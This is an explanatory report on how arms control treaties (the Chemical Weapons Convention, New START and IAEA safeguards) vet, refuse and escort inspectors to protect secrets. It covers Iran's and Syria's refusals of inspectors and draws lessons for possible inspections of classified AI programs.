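# Vetting, nationality limits and escort rules for treaty inspectors, and their use in inspecting classified AI programs

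## What are these rules, and which secrets do they protect?

In an on-site inspection, officials visit a place inside another state to check whether that state is keeping an arms control agreement. Inspections are one part of verification, which the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines as the process by which one country assesses another's compliance. Satellites can provide some of the evidence from outside, but they cannot take a sample from a pipe or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. *After New START* (2026), an article on the end of the last US–Russian nuclear treaty, concludes that satellites give less confidence than inspections.

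Treaty inspectors are usually foreigners and may work for a rival. The inspected state has to show them enough to prove that it is complying, while keeping secret how its warheads work, how its companies make their products and how its guards protect the site. Treaties handle this partly with rules about who may inspect, who escorts them, and what they may carry, photograph, write down and take home. A treaty limiting artificial intelligence would face the same problem if its inspectors had to look into classified programs.

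How well a promise of confidentiality protects secrets depends largely on who employs the inspector. A treaty-body inspector works for an international organisation and owes it confidentiality. In a party-on-party inspection, officials of one treaty party inspect another and report to their own government. A promise of confidentiality does little there, because the purpose of the visit is to inform the rival government.

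### Three regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and binds almost every state. Its inspectors work for the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They inspect weapons sites, as well as commercial plants that handle chemicals that could be used in weapons. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023, so the secrets at stake are now often those of ordinary companies. Part II of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) sets the general rules for inspections.

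The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna runs nuclear safeguards, which are checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from peaceful uses to bombs. Its inspectors audit records, measure nuclear material and fit seals. They work under two model texts, both in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). INFCIRC/153 (1972) is the model for the safeguards agreements that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and it limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" and records. The Additional Protocol (1997) gives the Agency access to more places and information in states that accept it. Because safeguards apply only to peaceful activities, paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lifts them while a state uses nuclear material for a permitted military purpose, such as submarine propulsion. The Agency's agreement to this arrangement may not involve classified knowledge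 of the military activity. Like the chemical convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no end date, and both models still apply in 2026.

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia alone, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022). Each side's officials inspected the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases to check the numbers that the two governments had exchanged. Before the pandemic, the two sides made eighteen visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

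The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. On 28 February 2023 Russia gave formal notice that it was suspending inspections and data exchanges (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year if Washington did the same, but the two sides did not agree to this, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day President Trump posted a call for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) quotes his post with evident doubt that he will follow through. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

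Efforts to replace New START have produced little so far. In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's President Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt found no arms-control commitments in their declaration and no time frame for the dialogue (2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Trump wants China in the next treaty, but China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the US and Russia each have more than 5,000 (AP 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*). New START's inspection rules are therefore useful mainly as a record of what two rivals once agreed to let each other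 do.

### One inspector, from nomination to final report

This example involves a chemist the OPCW has just hired and a state with a plant she may one day visit. Paragraph numbers below refer to Part II of the Verification Annex.

Under paragraph 1, the Technical Secretariat sends the state the inspector's name, nationality, rank, qualifications and experience. The state acknowledges receipt and then has 30 days to refuse her in writing. If it doesn't, she counts as designated, which makes her eligible to inspect there, though the state keeps a limited right to object later. Within the same 30 days, the state must provide a multiple-entry visa valid for at least two years (paragraph 10). Designation is not a security clearance, which is a government's own decision that a person may receive secrets up to a stated level, and any background check is left to the state.

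When the OPCW decides to inspect a plant, it must tell the state the type of inspection, the site, the arrival time and the inspectors' names (paragraph 32). Once notified, the state has one hour to acknowledge the notice and may no longer have any of the named inspectors removed from the team (paragraph 5).

At the point of entry, officials may examine an inspector's instruments under paragraph 29. They compare each item with the description of the approved equipment and may exclude anything that does not match or that lacks the Secretariat's authentication. They may not inspect her notes, because paragraph 11 gives her papers the same inviolability as a diplomat's. That paragraph also lets the team use codes when it communicates with headquarters.

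The inspected state then ensures the team's safe travel to the site, either by providing an escort (officials who accompany the inspectors) or by other means. It must help the team get there within 12 hours of arriving in the country. Plant representatives brief the team for at most three hours on the facility, its activities and its safety rules.

Once inside, the inspectors choose what to inspect, within the mandate that the OPCW's Director-General has issued. The state's representatives may accompany them throughout, provided they do not delay or hinder the inspectors (paragraph 41). The inspectors may not operate the plant themselves and must ask the facility's representative to carry out any operation they need. At their request, a representative also takes photographs (paragraph 48) and draws samples while they watch, unless both sides have agreed in advance that the team may take the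 samples itself (paragraph 52). The inspectors may interview any of the staff, with a representative of the state present (paragraph 46).

Within 24 hours of finishing, the team meets the state's representatives and gives them its preliminary findings in writing, with a list of samples and copies of the information it is taking away. The head of the team signs the document, and the state's representative countersigns only to show that he has taken notice of its contents. The inspectors then leave the country as soon as possible. Their final report is due within 10 days. Under paragraph 62, the report is confidential and may contain only facts relevant to compliance and an account of how the state cooperated. The state may attach comments before the report goes to the Director-General, who must receive it within 30 days of the inspection.

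An IAEA inspector follows a broadly similar process, and the Agency sends the inspected state a statement of results. An American inspector in Russia had less freedom to travel. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* left all movement within the country to the escort's discretion. Inspectors wore civilian clothes, with badges on site, and only one team could be at a site at a time. The escort also chose the place from which a missile's identification number had to be visible. If the inspectors or the escort broke the rules and the two sides could not settle the matter on the spot, the side with the complaint could write it into the inspection report and the other could add a reply. The findings then went to Washington.

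### Four ways a secret can leave a site

Secrets can leave a site through instruments and samples, photographs and notes, conversations with staff, or an inspector's memory. The rules cover some of these routes much better than others.

Instruments and samples can both reveal more than the inspection needs. A sample drawn to show that a vessel holds no nerve agent also contains whatever else was in the vessel, possibly including a company's unpublished recipe. For instruments, the safeguard is to allow only approved equipment. New START's negotiators specified the inspectors' kit down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to CFR. For samples, the Verification Annex makes on-site analysis the preferred option. The state's representatives may be present, and the state may keep a portion or a duplicate. The protection weakens if the team decides that it needs an outside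 laboratory. At least two OPCW-designated laboratories then analyse the material, and what remains goes back to the Secretariat. The state can use its own portion to find out what the sample contained, but it no longer controls the rest.

Under the chemical weapons rules, the inspected state takes the photographs and each side gets a copy, so the state knows exactly which images have left. The IAEA is more permissive. Its *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) treats taking photographs as part of the visual observation that inspectors may carry out on visits under the Additional Protocol. A state can also ask the IAEA to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises. The papers then stay there, normally at the facility, under IAEA seal, and inspectors can return to read them again. The seal should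 show whether anyone has tampered with the papers in the meantime. Handwritten notes are harder to control, because the OPCW team must hand over copies of what it has gathered, but the state may not search an inspector's papers to check that the copies are complete.

Conversation is a risk because staff know things that inspectors could not learn by looking, and a proud engineer may explain too much. A representative of the inspected state therefore sits in on interviews and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the team insists that it is relevant, the question goes to the state in writing, and the team may record any refusal in its report. This rule also weakens the inspection more clearly than the others do, because an employee who knows of a violation is unlikely to mention it in front of the state's representative, and the Verification Annex gives inspectors no right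 to a private interview.

Checks at the gate cannot stop inspectors from remembering what they see. The inspected state can influence who comes, through designation, but after that it relies on the inspectors' employer to prevent disclosure. A treaty body offers some protection. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 forbids the IAEA to pass on what it learns to any state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions for its governing board and for staff who need the information. Article 15 of the Additional Protocol adds that the Agency must have conditions of employment that protect confidential information, and procedures for breaches. When treaty parties inspect each other directly, the employer is the rival state, so this protection is lost. How much that matters depends on the secret. Inspectors who walk past a missile cannot then reproduce its engineering drawings, but they can remember an idea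 that fits into a sentence, and some of the most valuable secrets in AI are that simple.

### Limiting what inspectors see

States cannot check what inspectors remember, so they also try to limit what inspectors see. At sensitive sites they negotiate these limits with the inspectors, an arrangement called managed access. The state might cover an object, for example, or let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of touring the whole building. Article 7 of the Additional Protocol allows a state to ask for managed access to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial information. The arrangement must not prevent the Agency from doing what is needed to give "credible assurance" that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

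The older model text, INFCIRC/153, has a similar provision. Under paragraph 46, a state can ask the Agency to draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors can then compare the nuclear material that enters with the material that leaves, without studying the step itself.

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret, such as the radiation from a sealed warhead container, and shows inspectors only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. The inspected state has to trust that the device reveals nothing more, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged the answer.

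Managed access and information barriers work the same way whoever the inspector is, so they are separate from designation, nationality limits and escorts. In practice the two sets of measures affect each other, because a state that can hide more of a site has less reason to restrict who visits it.

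## Who can reject an inspector, on what grounds and how late?

States restrict who inspects them mainly by refusing individual inspectors by name. The Chemical Weapons Convention, New START and IAEA safeguards all give the inspected state this right, and each applies it to the whole country. A state that accepts an inspector therefore accepts her for every site where the treaty allows inspection.

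The right to reject inspectors exists to protect secrets. A government may suspect that a nominee works for an intelligence service, or know that she recently left a competitor of the company she would inspect. But a government that is hiding a violation can also use the right to exclude the inspectors most likely to find it, and outsiders usually can't tell which motive is behind a refusal. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state refuse any inspector for any reason, but sets a deadline. New START set no deadline but accepted only a few grounds. IAEA safeguards limit neither the grounds nor the timing, and in their original form they did not treat a state's silence as consent.

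### Chemical weapons: any reason, but not too late

The OPCW's Technical Secretariat sends its proposed names to every party to the convention, including those where it plans no inspection. Under paragraph 3 of Part II of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, only inspectors and assistants who have gone through this procedure may carry out inspections. Paragraph 8 applies the same procedure to names added later.

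A state that stays silent for 30 days after acknowledging the list of inspectors is treated as having accepted them. The deadline for visas runs from the same acknowledgement. The state must acknowledge the list immediately, but paragraph 2 has no rule for a state that never does. A government that ignored the list would breach the convention, but it is unclear when, if ever, the names on it would become final.

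A state that objects does not have to say why. The person cannot then take part in inspections on the state's territory or anywhere else under its control, and the Secretariat proposes more names if it needs them. Not having to give a reason helps a government whose doubts come from a secret source, which an explanation could expose, but the Secretariat may never learn whether the doubts were genuine.

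A state can object to an inspector it has already accepted. The objection takes effect 30 days after the Secretariat receives it, and the inspector then loses her eligibility for that state (de-designation). If the Secretariat receives an objection on 1 March, her designation ends on 31 March, so the OPCW could still put her on the team for an inspection on 20 March. Once the state has received notice of that inspection, paragraph 5 forbids it to seek her removal from the team.

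The cut-off matters because the state first learns from that notice who will go where. It can't wait until it hears that an expert in nerve agents is coming to a particular plant and then reject her. It has to judge every inspector against its most sensitive site, perhaps years in advance, knowing little more than her nationality, her rank and a summary of her career. A cautious state may therefore refuse more people at the start.

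Paragraph 6 limits a state's power to reject inspectors by requiring it to accept enough of them for the OPCW to rotate them and have people available. If the Director-General thinks that refusals are preventing this or otherwise hampering the Secretariat's work, paragraph 7 requires a referral to the Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that supervises the organisation. Paragraph 7 sets no number or penalty and does not say what the Council should do. It also mentions only the refusal of "proposed" inspectors. A state that accepted everyone and then removed them one by one could still violate paragraph 6, but the Director-General would have a less clear basis for a referral.

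Two states can sometimes refuse the same inspector. If one party has a facility on another party's territory, such as a depot in an allied country, paragraph 9 requires inspectors to be designated for both states. If the host country has not joined the convention, paragraph 20 requires the facility's owner to take "all necessary measures" to have that country accept the inspectors. An owner that fails to ensure access must show that it took those measures.

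### New START: a few grounds, at any time

New START allowed far fewer refusals. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explained the procedure to the Senate. Within 25 days of the treaty's entry into force, each side gave the other a list of up to 300 inspectors, all of them its own citizens. Visas were due within 30 days after that, so that inspections could begin by day 60. Each side told the other whether it accepted or objected to the people on the list.

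A party could refuse an inspector only if she was under indictment for a crime on its territory, had a criminal conviction, had been expelled by that party, or had lost her place on the list for breaking inspection rules. It could not refuse her on a general suspicion of spying.

The inspected state could object to an inspector it had already accepted at any time while the treaty was in force, but again only over an indictment, a conviction, an expulsion or a breach of the rules. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* then required the other side to take the inspector off the list and, if she was in the country, to recall her promptly. The Annex made no exception for a team that had already arrived, so an inspection could lose a member halfway through, which the chemical convention's cut-off is meant to prevent.

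The crews of the inspectors' aircraft had no such protection. A party could refuse any crew member as "unacceptable", even after agreeing to them. Neither side had much reason to mind, because the crew stayed at the point of entry while the inspectors went on to the base to see the missiles.

The US analysis does not explain why two nuclear rivals gave up the right to refuse each other's inspectors on suspicion, but the way the treaty worked suggests some reasons. Every inspector reported to the rival government, so if suspicion had been enough, either side could have called all 300 security risks and rejected them. Replacing them would have taken more than a year, because a party could update its list at most once every 45 days and add no more than 30 names each time.

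New START also had no neutral official to decide whether a refusal was fair. The two governments could only argue the point with each other, for instance in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, their joint body for dealing with problems under the treaty. Such disputes are easier to settle when the permitted grounds are matters of record, like an indictment or an expulsion. Each government wanted to keep out the other side's inspectors, but it also had an interest in limiting the grounds for refusal because it wanted its own inspectors admitted.

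Each side therefore had to admit people it suspected of spying if it had never charged or expelled them, and it relied on escorts and equipment checks to limit the harm they could do. The limit on rejecting inspectors was somewhat weaker than it looks, because governments have a good deal of control over whom they prosecute and expel, and the Annex left it to the inspected state to establish that an inspector had broken the rules. A government determined to remove someone could probably have found grounds, but it would have had to take a formal step that the other side could see, dispute and reciprocate, whereas a state can remove an OPCW inspector by sending a letter.

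A government that urgently needed to keep foreigners out of a base could also, in exceptional circumstances, temporarily exempt the whole facility from inspection, for example while an air base was supporting a military operation or after a natural disaster. It had to explain the exemption through diplomatic channels, and the two sides agreed that exemptions should be infrequent.

The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on almost the same short list of grounds in START I, the 1991 treaty that New START replaced. Under its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, each side could list up to 400 inspectors, with their names, dates and places of birth and, if available, passport numbers. A government needs these details to search its own police and immigration files, so requiring them makes sense if only such records can justify a refusal. The other side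 had 20 days to reply, and the visas it issued had to be valid for at least 24 months.

START I also allowed each side up to 300 monitors, who continuously watched certain facilities. A state could refuse a proposed monitor as freely as it could refuse an aircrew member, probably because someone who lives beside a missile plant for months has more chances to learn things and make contacts than an inspector on a short visit. But once the state had accepted a monitor, it could demand her recall only for an indictment, a conviction, an expulsion or a breach of the rules.

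New START had no monitors and changed the other START I rules only slightly. When a state first reviewed the list, it could reject anyone who had earlier been removed at its request for a breach. It could also drop aircrew it had already accepted simply because it now found them unacceptable, whereas START I had required a specific ground. The two governments kept that requirement for inspectors while trying to make verification simpler and cheaper, which suggests that neither had found it intolerable in practice.

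### The IAEA: consent first

The IAEA originally required a state's express consent to each inspector. This rule goes back at least to *The Agency's Inspectors* (1960), a guide to negotiating inspection agreements. The guide was issued by the IAEA's Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the Agency's work. The Director General would propose an inspector, and the state would answer within 30 days. The state could object then or at any later time, and the Director General would have to propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals threatened inspections, the Director General could take the matter to the Board. The IAEA repeated the rule in a new version of the guide in 1961.

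A proposal before the Board in 1960 would have given states even more influence by letting the inspected country put an inspector of its choice on the team. Countries that supplied the Agency with nuclear material or special equipment would have had the same right. The Board put off the decision.

The IAEA kept the consent rule when it drew up INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 9 requires the Agency to "secure the consent of the State" to each designation. Paragraph 85 again gives the state 30 days to answer, but the Director General may designate only officials whom the state has accepted, so an inspector stays ineligible if the state doesn't reply. The one exception is at the start of an agreement. If the two sides can't complete the first designations within 30 days, the Agency may use temporary inspectors to check the state's initial report and the design of its facilities.

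Under paragraph 85, a state can also have an inspector's designation withdrawn whenever it asks. Unlike at the OPCW, there is no 30-day delay, and the state can still object after receiving notice of an inspection. The Agency normally has to name its inspectors at least a week before a routine inspection, or 24 hours before one at a plant with more sensitive material, so the state has time to object. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA appoints new head of inspections*, Iran objected even to two inspectors who had recently worked there, a decision that the Agency's then head, Yukiya Amano, learned of "with great regret".

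If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer them to the Board "with a view to appropriate action". INFCIRC/153 does not specify how many refusals count as repeated, and it is doubtful whether a state that never answers has refused anyone. Paragraph 86 requires only that the state issue visas "as quickly as possible".

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq in 1991 led the IAEA to rethink its methods and become more interested in unannounced inspections. Its Secretariat explained why in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995). If an operator can't predict when inspectors will come, a modest number of random visits supports a conclusion about all the material they might have checked. The IAEA then needs fewer inspections than it would with advance notice.

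A visa application tells the state that an inspector is coming, so the Secretariat called visa-free entry or multiple-entry visas "essential" for inspections without notice. It also wanted simpler designation of inspectors, which would help the Agency keep a larger pool of them ready to travel. Existing agreements already allowed some unannounced inspections and contained a general duty to cooperate. But the Secretariat concluded that this duty did not oblige states to accept simpler designation, so it needed their agreement to a new arrangement.

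The first draft, from 1996, appears in full in a negotiating history by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The Secretariat proposed that a state's silence should count as acceptance after two months. The draft had no article on visas, apparently because the Secretariat now thought that existing agreements covered them.

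Article 11 of the final text of the IAEA's Additional Protocol gives a state three months after receiving the Agency's notice to check a proposed inspector and reject them, one month more than the draft allowed. The final text also added two provisions that help the Agency. A notice sent by registered mail counts as received seven days later, so a government can't delay the deadline by failing to acknowledge it. Under Article 12, a state must issue any visa an inspector needs within one month of the request and make it valid for at least a year.

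INFCIRC/153 gives a state 30 days to respond to a proposed inspector, but a state that never responded could leave the Agency without an inspector indefinitely. The protocol allows three months, after which silence counts as acceptance. The protocol prevails where the two texts conflict, so a state that has brought it into force can no longer block an inspector by staying silent.

The protocol does not limit the grounds for refusal, and a state can still have an inspector's designation withdrawn on request. It deals with governments that are slow or disorganised, or that would rather stall than say no, but it does much less about those willing to object openly.

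### What the choices do to secrecy and obstruction

The table compares the rules on five points. New START's rules are those for inspectors, not aircrew.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START (expired 2026) | IAEA, INFCIRC/153 | IAEA, Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of silence | Acceptance, 30 days after the state acknowledges the list | Each side was to notify agreement or objection | No designation | Acceptance, three months after receipt |
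| Permitted grounds | Any; no reason needed | Indictment, conviction, expulsion or breach of inspection rules | Any; no reason needed | Any; no reason needed |
| Latest moment | Before notice of the inspection; later objections take 30 days to work | Any time, even during a visit | Any time | Any time |
| Remedy for overuse | More names; referral to the Executive Council | No special remedy; a dispute between the parties | Other names; referral of repeated refusals to the Board | As under INFCIRC/153 |
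| Who judges overuse | Director-General, then Executive Council | The two governments | Director General, then Board of Governors | As under INFCIRC/153 |

A state gives up little secrecy when its silence counts as acceptance of an inspector, because it only has to finish its checks in time and can usually object later if it misses something. The rule does more to limit obstruction. If an inspector needs explicit approval, a government can delay for months and blame its bureaucracy, and the Agency has no refusal to show the Board. Under the silence rule, the government has to object in writing to keep her out.

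Letting a state reject inspectors for any reason protects secrets best, because the state can act on a hunch or on intelligence that it will never reveal. The damage to an inspection depends on whom the state refuses. Specialists are scarce, so a government could reject the few people who understand a process and still keep its rejection rate low by accepting dozens of generalists. Inspectors may also become more timid if they know that a country could bar them for asking awkward questions.

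That danger is greatest when a state can refuse an inspector for any reason and at any time, as under both IAEA texts. The state can watch an inspector at work and remove her once she gets close to finding something. The chemical convention makes this harder, because an objection made after notice of an inspection arrives can't affect that inspection, but the state can still bar her from future ones. Under New START, an inspector who kept to the rules was much better protected.

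The OPCW's Executive Council and the IAEA's Board both consist of member states, so their decisions are partly political. If a state doesn't have to explain its refusals, nobody else can tell whether any one of them was justified, so the Council or the Board can judge only the overall pattern. A state that refuses few people therefore has little to fear from either body, even if it chooses carefully whom to refuse. Because New START specified grounds for refusal, the other government could challenge a single refusal on the facts, but it had no higher authority to appeal to.

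START I's treatment of monitors lies between these systems. A state could refuse a monitor for any reason before she arrived, but afterwards only on a specific ground. This lets a government act initially on secret suspicions, while protecting monitors who have started work from retaliation for doing it well. The rule would not stop a government from refusing every monitor before arrival, so a treaty that copied it would also need something like the OPCW's requirement to accept a sufficient number.

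## What has happened when governments rejected inspectors?

Most of what outsiders know about refused inspectors comes from Iran's case. Its safeguards agreement follows INFCIRC/153, so Iran can refuse any inspector at any time without giving a reason. It has done so repeatedly since 2006.

### Iran's first refusals, 2006 to 2010

In December 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which makes uranium usable in reactor fuel and, if taken further, in bombs. Less than a month later Iran rejected 48 inspectors in a single letter. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007), Iran objected to 38 people it had already accepted and turned down ten more proposed to replace departing staff. The Agency asked Iran to reconsider, warning that the rejections would reduce the Agency's flexibility and make its use of resources less efficient,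 but a month later Iran had not answered.

Iranian officials gave different explanations for the decision to bar 38 IAEA inspectors. The inspectors were French, British, German and Canadian nationals, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Two Can Play at This Game* (2007). The head of the Iranian parliament's foreign affairs commission said that nationality was "not the main basis" for the decision, but gave no other (Ynetnews' *Iran bars 38 UN atomic inspectors*). An anonymous Iranian diplomat complained of inspectors who behaved unprofessionally (Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors*, 2007).

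The damage to inspections seems to have been small. Fleming (2007) said in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* that the Agency still had enough inspectors to do its work. In February the Agency reported that it could still verify that Iran had not diverted any declared nuclear material. It said it could not rule out undeclared activities because Iran had not applied the Additional Protocol or answered old questions, and it did not mention a shortage of inspectors.

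In 2010 Iran objected to only two inspectors, this time over what they had reported. Crail's *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report* traces the dispute to a laboratory visit that January. Someone there, presumably an Iranian technician, told the inspectors about research on pyroprocessing, a technique for producing uranium metal that could also be useful in a weapons programme. When inspectors returned in April, the equipment was gone. The IAEA included this in its May report, and Iran denied doing the research or removing the equipment. On 10 June Iran objected to the two inspectors, citing "false and wrong statements" in the report.

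A week earlier, Iran had announced a more general policy that if confidential information from inspections leaked or reached the media, its first response would be to withdraw the designation of the "relevant inspector(s)" (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2010). States have good reason to worry about leaks, but IAEA reports go to every government on the Board, so a leak is weak evidence against the inspector who gathered the information. Under Iran's policy, she could lose her designation because a diplomat leaked it. Iran accused the two inspectors of getting things wrong, not of leaking.

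The IAEA agreed that Iran could object to inspectors but rejected its reason and said the May report was accurate. It again asked Iran to take back the 38 inspectors rejected in 2007 and four others whose removal Iran had requested since 2006. The IAEA had been making such requests for more than three years without success, though Iran had recently accepted five new inspectors.

By then Iran had removed 44 people, and some Western governments on the Board thought this might violate its safeguards agreement, according to the Associated Press (2010). The US ambassador, Glyn Davies, argued that the refusals were impeding inspections enough for the Board to act, and that no state had ever banned inspectors "because they report accurately". Iran's ambassador replied that his country had accepted 150 inspectors and that usually only about ten worked there at a time. The Non-Aligned Movement, a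 bloc of 118 developing countries that includes Iran, pointed out that safeguards agreements do not require a state to justify its objections.

Iran's supporters were right on that last point. A former IAEA safeguards official told Crail that an arbitration tribunal would probably not find the removals unlawful, and that the Director General could only draw attention to Iran's bad faith. The figure of 150 is a weaker defence. The Agency could fill a team from that many people, but they may not have known the plants, and the IAEA's complaint was that Iran kept objecting to those who did.

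### The enrichment specialists

By 2023 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. That September it withdrew the designation of several inspectors, shortly after removing another. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that Iran had excluded about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He would not say how many inspectors that was.

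Grossi, the Agency's head since 2019, conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the step, but condemned it as "disproportionate and unprecedented". "Unprecedented" is hard to reconcile with Iran's removal of 38 inspectors in 2007, unless he meant that Iran had never removed so much expertise at once. He had a stronger case for "disproportionate", because these inspectors had done essential work at the plants that worried the Agency most.

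Iran gave two explanations that do not fit together well, and neither mentioned a leaked secret. Its foreign ministry called the removals a response to "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, which had threatened that week to seek a new resolution against Iran at the Board (AFP, *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion*, 2023). That explanation does not require the inspectors to have done anything wrong. The following month Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that the inspectors themselves had "politically oriented agendas" (Davenport, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, 2023). The Iranian news agency Tasnim reported that the inspectors were French and German, which fits the foreign ministry's explanation better (*IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*).

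Inspections continued, but Grossi called the loss "a very serious blow" and said that preparing inspectors with the necessary experience takes a long time (Newsday (2023)). In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), he reported that the removals "directly and seriously" affected the Agency's work, particularly at the enrichment plants. He did not identify a check that inspectors had missed or done badly as a result, so outsiders largely have to take the Agency's word for the size of the damage. Real damage is plausible because someone who has spent years in enrichment plants may notice a change in the pipework that a generalist would miss, though nobody can list what an absent expert would have noticed.

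The four Western governments protested within days in a *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023). The Board took no action at its November meeting, but in June 2024 it passed a resolution calling on Iran to reverse the withdrawals, among other demands. That same month Eslami told Grossi that Iran's position on the inspectors "will remain as it is".

Grossi then sought a compromise. When he visited Tehran in November 2024, Iran tentatively agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors. A week later the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. Grossi proposed the four inspectors by letter on 12 December, and Iran rejected them four days later, blaming events around the Board meeting.

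That same month, Iran agreed to more frequent and more intensive inspections at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant where it had just sharply increased production. Anyone judging cooperation by the number of visits would have thought it was improving, even though Iran was refusing some of the best-qualified inspectors.

In a *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran called the right to withdraw designations a "sovereign prerogative" and argued that removing a few inspectors mattered little given the large number it had approved and the amount of inspection it allowed. It also said it was ready to accept new designations, although it had turned down the four experienced candidates less than six months earlier.

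### After the bombing: no access for anyone

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in bombing its nuclear sites. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the Agency (IAEA (2025)). Unlike the earlier refusals, these events kept even the inspectors Iran had accepted from visiting the bombed plants.

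Iran has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites. In August 2025 its Supreme National Security Council allowed a team to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor, though the foreign minister said full cooperation had not resumed (Press TV's *Iran's foreign minister* (2025)). In November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had been able to visit almost all the unaffected facilities in Tehran (IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*). A new war began on 28 February 2026 and included further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

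In June 2026 US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return, but the next day Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for the Agency to inspect the bombed sites (Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026)). The sites were still closed to inspectors in November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The Agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Its only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter had been at Bushehr (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)).

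Iran argues that it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Its ambassador told the Board that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that Iran has also cited an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme. The offer gives Iran a reason to be more suspicious of anyone who has been inside its plants, including inspectors.

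Better rules on designation would not have prevented any of this. Iran's earlier refusals could still matter if the sites reopen. The Agency will want inspectors who remember the enrichment plants from before the bombing, and Iran had excluded some of those inspectors by 2023.

### Syria and the lead expert

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared weapons and production plants. The OPCW (2021) reported that all the chemicals Syria had declared and shipped abroad had been destroyed. But the organisation doubted that Syria had declared everything, and it assigned a small group of specialists, the Declaration Assessment Team, to resolve the gaps. The team travelled to Damascus for rounds of technical talks.

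In April 2021 the OPCW began trying to arrange the 25th round of talks with Syria, and proposed May. Syria did not answer until August, when it suggested October, and then it refused a visa to one member of the OPCW's team. The OPCW replied that the expert had been to Syria "on multiple occasions over the past seven years" and that Syria had no right to choose the team (Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021)). The expert was the team's technical lead, and Syria's foreign minister later made excluding the expert a condition for holding the talks, according to a Security Council briefing by the United Nations. The two sides agreed to exchange letters in the meantime, though the minister acknowledged that letters could not replace meetings.

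Oddly, Syria withheld a visa instead of using its right under the convention to object to an inspector. One possible explanation is that this right may not have covered the team, which came for consultations about a declaration. A visa refusal also takes effect immediately, whereas an objection takes 30 days.

The deadlock was partly the OPCW's own decision, because it could have sent the rest of the team and chose not to. It had a strong reason to refuse, since going ahead without its lead expert would have shown Syria and other governments that they could remove whoever asked the hardest questions. The deadlock left a gap of more than two and a half years between rounds.

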